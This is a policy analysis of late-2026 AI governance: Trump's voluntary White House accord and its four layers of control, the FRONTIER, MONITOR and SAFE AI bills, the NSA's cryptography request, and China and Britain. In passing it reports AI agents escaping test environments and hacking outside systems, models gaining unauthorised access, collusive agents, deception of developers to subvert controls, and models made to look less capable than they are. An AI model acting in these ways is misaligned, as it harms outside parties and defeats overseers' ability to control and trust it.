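The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the letter in which AI company employees asked for help with pacing AI development. The office puts the number of signatures at more than 1,300. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. It provides only for measuring this process, although the employees wanted tools to slow it. Even measuring it may be difficult,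 as METR found at Anthropic.

Few AI bills in Congress reached a vote. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

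### The "hoax" remark and the White House accord

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development the same month. On 14 September, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

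Two days later a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding federal standards. The groups wanted the government to write the standards, independent auditors to check them, and states to remain free to go further.

Trump chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI in general, so the accord also covers systems far below superintelligence in the usual sense. It calls for four layers of control:

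1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

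Each company designs the first layer itself, and the second, third and fourth layers check it. The accord doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company with weak controls that worked as intended could satisfy every layer. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text says that laws might eventually make sense.

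The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, a second internal team would have helped little at OpenAI without someone who could make the executives listen. The board committee is supposed to do that, but no regulator backs it.

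### The task force and a request to pause cryptography

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the accord's third layer more definite, though companies have only promised to meet it and would not break the law by missing it.

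Trump's tone also softened. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are consistent if he means voluntary controls and perhaps some emergency powers by guardrails. They suggest he is unlikely to accept a licensing system. His condition for accepting guardrails is based on America's lead over China, not the size of the risk.

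The most recent request concerned the cryptography that protects banking, messaging and state secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses their AI had helped them find. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies responded on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

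Like the 2014 gain-of-function pause, the request concerned one field whose results could themselves be dangerous, but this time the government had no funding to withhold, so it had to ask. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Her argument is strongest for codes, which defenders can replace once they know about a weakness.

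### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

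All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what officials would need to find before blocking one. The entries for the FRONTIER Act's emergency power come from the July version.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
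| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | None needed, since release requires approval | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order |
| Who bears the burden of proof in practice | The government | The developer | The developer for meeting standards, the government for emergency orders |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
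| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes |

Uncertainty about a model's risk favours the company under the FRONTIER Act and delay under the MONITOR Act. Suppose expert assessors cannot agree whether a new model has a 0.01% or a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would struggle to call the danger imminent, so the company could carry on. Given the same test results, the regulator under the MONITOR Act could wait for better evidence before approving the release.

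The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Independent organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would need only a certificate that they had followed their chosen framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explains. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verification industry remained independent of the AI companies, which would partly address the doubts about METR's independence.

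The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable risk. It treats a developer's safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the comparative standard, and it could permit a lot of risk. In Charles Jones's model, the prospect of doubled lifespans can raise the acceptable risk of extinction about sixfold, so an official who believed a company's promises about medicine might accept far more risk than one who didn't. The definition, as written, also doesn't compare releasing the model now with releasing it after another year of safety work.

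A company would have to report certain incidents even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, lists theft of a model's weights, a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls, and loss of control. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. Officials would learn about many small failures but could order a suspension only when a catastrophe was imminent. The suspension power would at least cover models that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, so it could address some dangers that a staggered release would not.

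The MONITOR Act would put the heaviest burden on developers, but they would need a licence only to release a model, so they could keep improving it internally while they waited for approval.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three aimed at development itself. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. The bill would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

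If CAISI limited a company's growth to eight points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company would have to leave nine months between its last model and one that scored six points higher. At the pace of the best open-weight models, which have recently improved by about 13 points a year, the gap would be five and a half months. The draft has companies specify the limits, so a weak regulator might accept generous ones. The government would also have to prevent companies from making a model look less capable than it was.

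Rep. Sara Jacobs cited recent incidents as the reason for the bill. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy argued more mildly that developers should show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, and that states such as Utah should be able to set their own safeguards.

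None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting at frontier developers. Obernolte, who co-wrote that version, had not formally joined the revised bill by December, but Trahan was still talking to him.

Companies have tried to influence the legislation too. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. That would conflict with Amodei's call for the government to block unsafe releases. He published his five principles for legislation the following month, and lawmakers can fairly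 ask whether the company would lobby for those principles or for the draft bill.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in early January. They will then decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, and that should help proposals whose sponsors are nearly all Democrats. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors must reintroduce them.

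Passing a law is harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto anything he regarded as robust regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Republican support still matters. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Moran, the Republican behind the July kill-switch bill, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. An emergency shutdown power could therefore be easier to pass than a limit on growth.

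The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth might also take effect too late to slow the automation of AI research. The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by then.

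### China and Britain

Chinese official publications have described the danger more starkly than Trump has. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that Chinese officials can discuss extinction without breaking with the party, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

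On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. The Chinese news site ifeng described this in a headline as fitting AI with a "safety valve", which suggests regulation meant to let development continue. China's leaders also have a reason not to volunteer for a slowdown, since it could preserve the American lead.

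The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. It would let either side warn the other that an AI system had escaped, or explain that a cyberattack was an accident, before the other retaliated. MIRI's researchers proposed such secure channels as an early step towards their treaty. A hotline requires no inspectors and doesn't limit anyone's research, which helps explain why rivals can agree on one while still racing.

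Britain has proposed a compact through the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Those members could regulate all the leading developers, whereas Britain alone has little authority over American or Chinese companies. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. A compact would probably have to be weak enough for both Trump and the Chinese government to accept, unless one of them first decided that slower AI development was in their own interest.

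### Whether security dangers explain what governments did

Much of this record fits the explanation that governments acted on demonstrated, near-term security dangers and paid little attention to estimates of extinction risk. Washington's two specific requests, on GPT-5.6 and on cryptography, both concerned attacks on computer systems. The NSA decides which models qualify for early review, and the head of the intelligence services leads the task force. The accord's clause on unintended hacking followed disclosures by three of its signatories, including Anthropic, which had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The June order contains no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and Trump has publicly rejected the idea of extinction.

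The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 because of what the model had been shown capable of doing, before anyone outside the company could misuse it. Testers can check whether a model can hack by giving it a practice network to break into. No comparable test exists for whether a future system will escape human control, so a security agency has much less to act on. Officials can't use a forecast of extinction, whether 5% or 50%, to decide which model to restrict.

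Several facts count against the explanation that governments act on demonstrated danger. If such danger were enough, the summer's incidents should have produced binding rules, but the administration's main response was a promise by companies to police themselves. Some lawmakers also take extinction seriously. Senator Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he has heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years", and his licensing bill followed less than three months later. Sanders wants to ban a technology that doesn't yet exist. The SAFE AI Act's power over capability growth mostly targets what automated research might lead to, not harm it has already caused.

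The two kinds of danger are also less distinct than the explanation implies. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a stranger's computer is both a security problem and evidence about whether people can control more capable agents. Schiff's essay treats "rogue collusive AI agents" as a sign of worse to come. A lawmaker who cites the incidents might be worried about next year's cyberattacks, the end of humanity or both.

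Public alarm probably affected the timing of the accord, which came only 15 days after Trump's "hoax" remark, with an election five weeks away. Polls already showed that most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. But Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and new reports of incidents all came within the same few weeks, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Public opinion may matter more in the next presidential election, as a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

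The resignations seem to have influenced Congress and campaigners more than the White House. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Former employees can say that a company ignored its own rules, which is a direct argument against self-regulation. The campaigners made this argument in their letter to the Senate. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed an agreement based on self-regulation.

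Financial interests, however, weigh against a slowdown. In September Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to the Reuters report that Basu cites, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The valuation more reliably indicates what a slowdown might cost investors. Trump's June order lists economic investment in AI among his administration's achievements, so he has an obvious reason not to interrupt it.

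Rivalry with China explains more of what the security account leaves out. The firmest slowdown the United States imposed in 2026 fell on Chinese companies. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely. A government concerned only with dangerous AI would have restricted American developers first, because they built the most capable systems and reported many of the worst escapes.

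Staggering the release of GPT-5.6 did little to weaken the United States' position against China, because Chinese companies also had to wait for public access. A pause in cryptography research would also leave most American AI development unaffected. Limiting how fast American companies improve their models would be a much larger concession, and Trump has said he would refuse guardrails that left the country far behind. His administration has accepted short or narrow delays on the basis of security evidence, but supporters of a general slowdown would also have to address his concern about falling behind.
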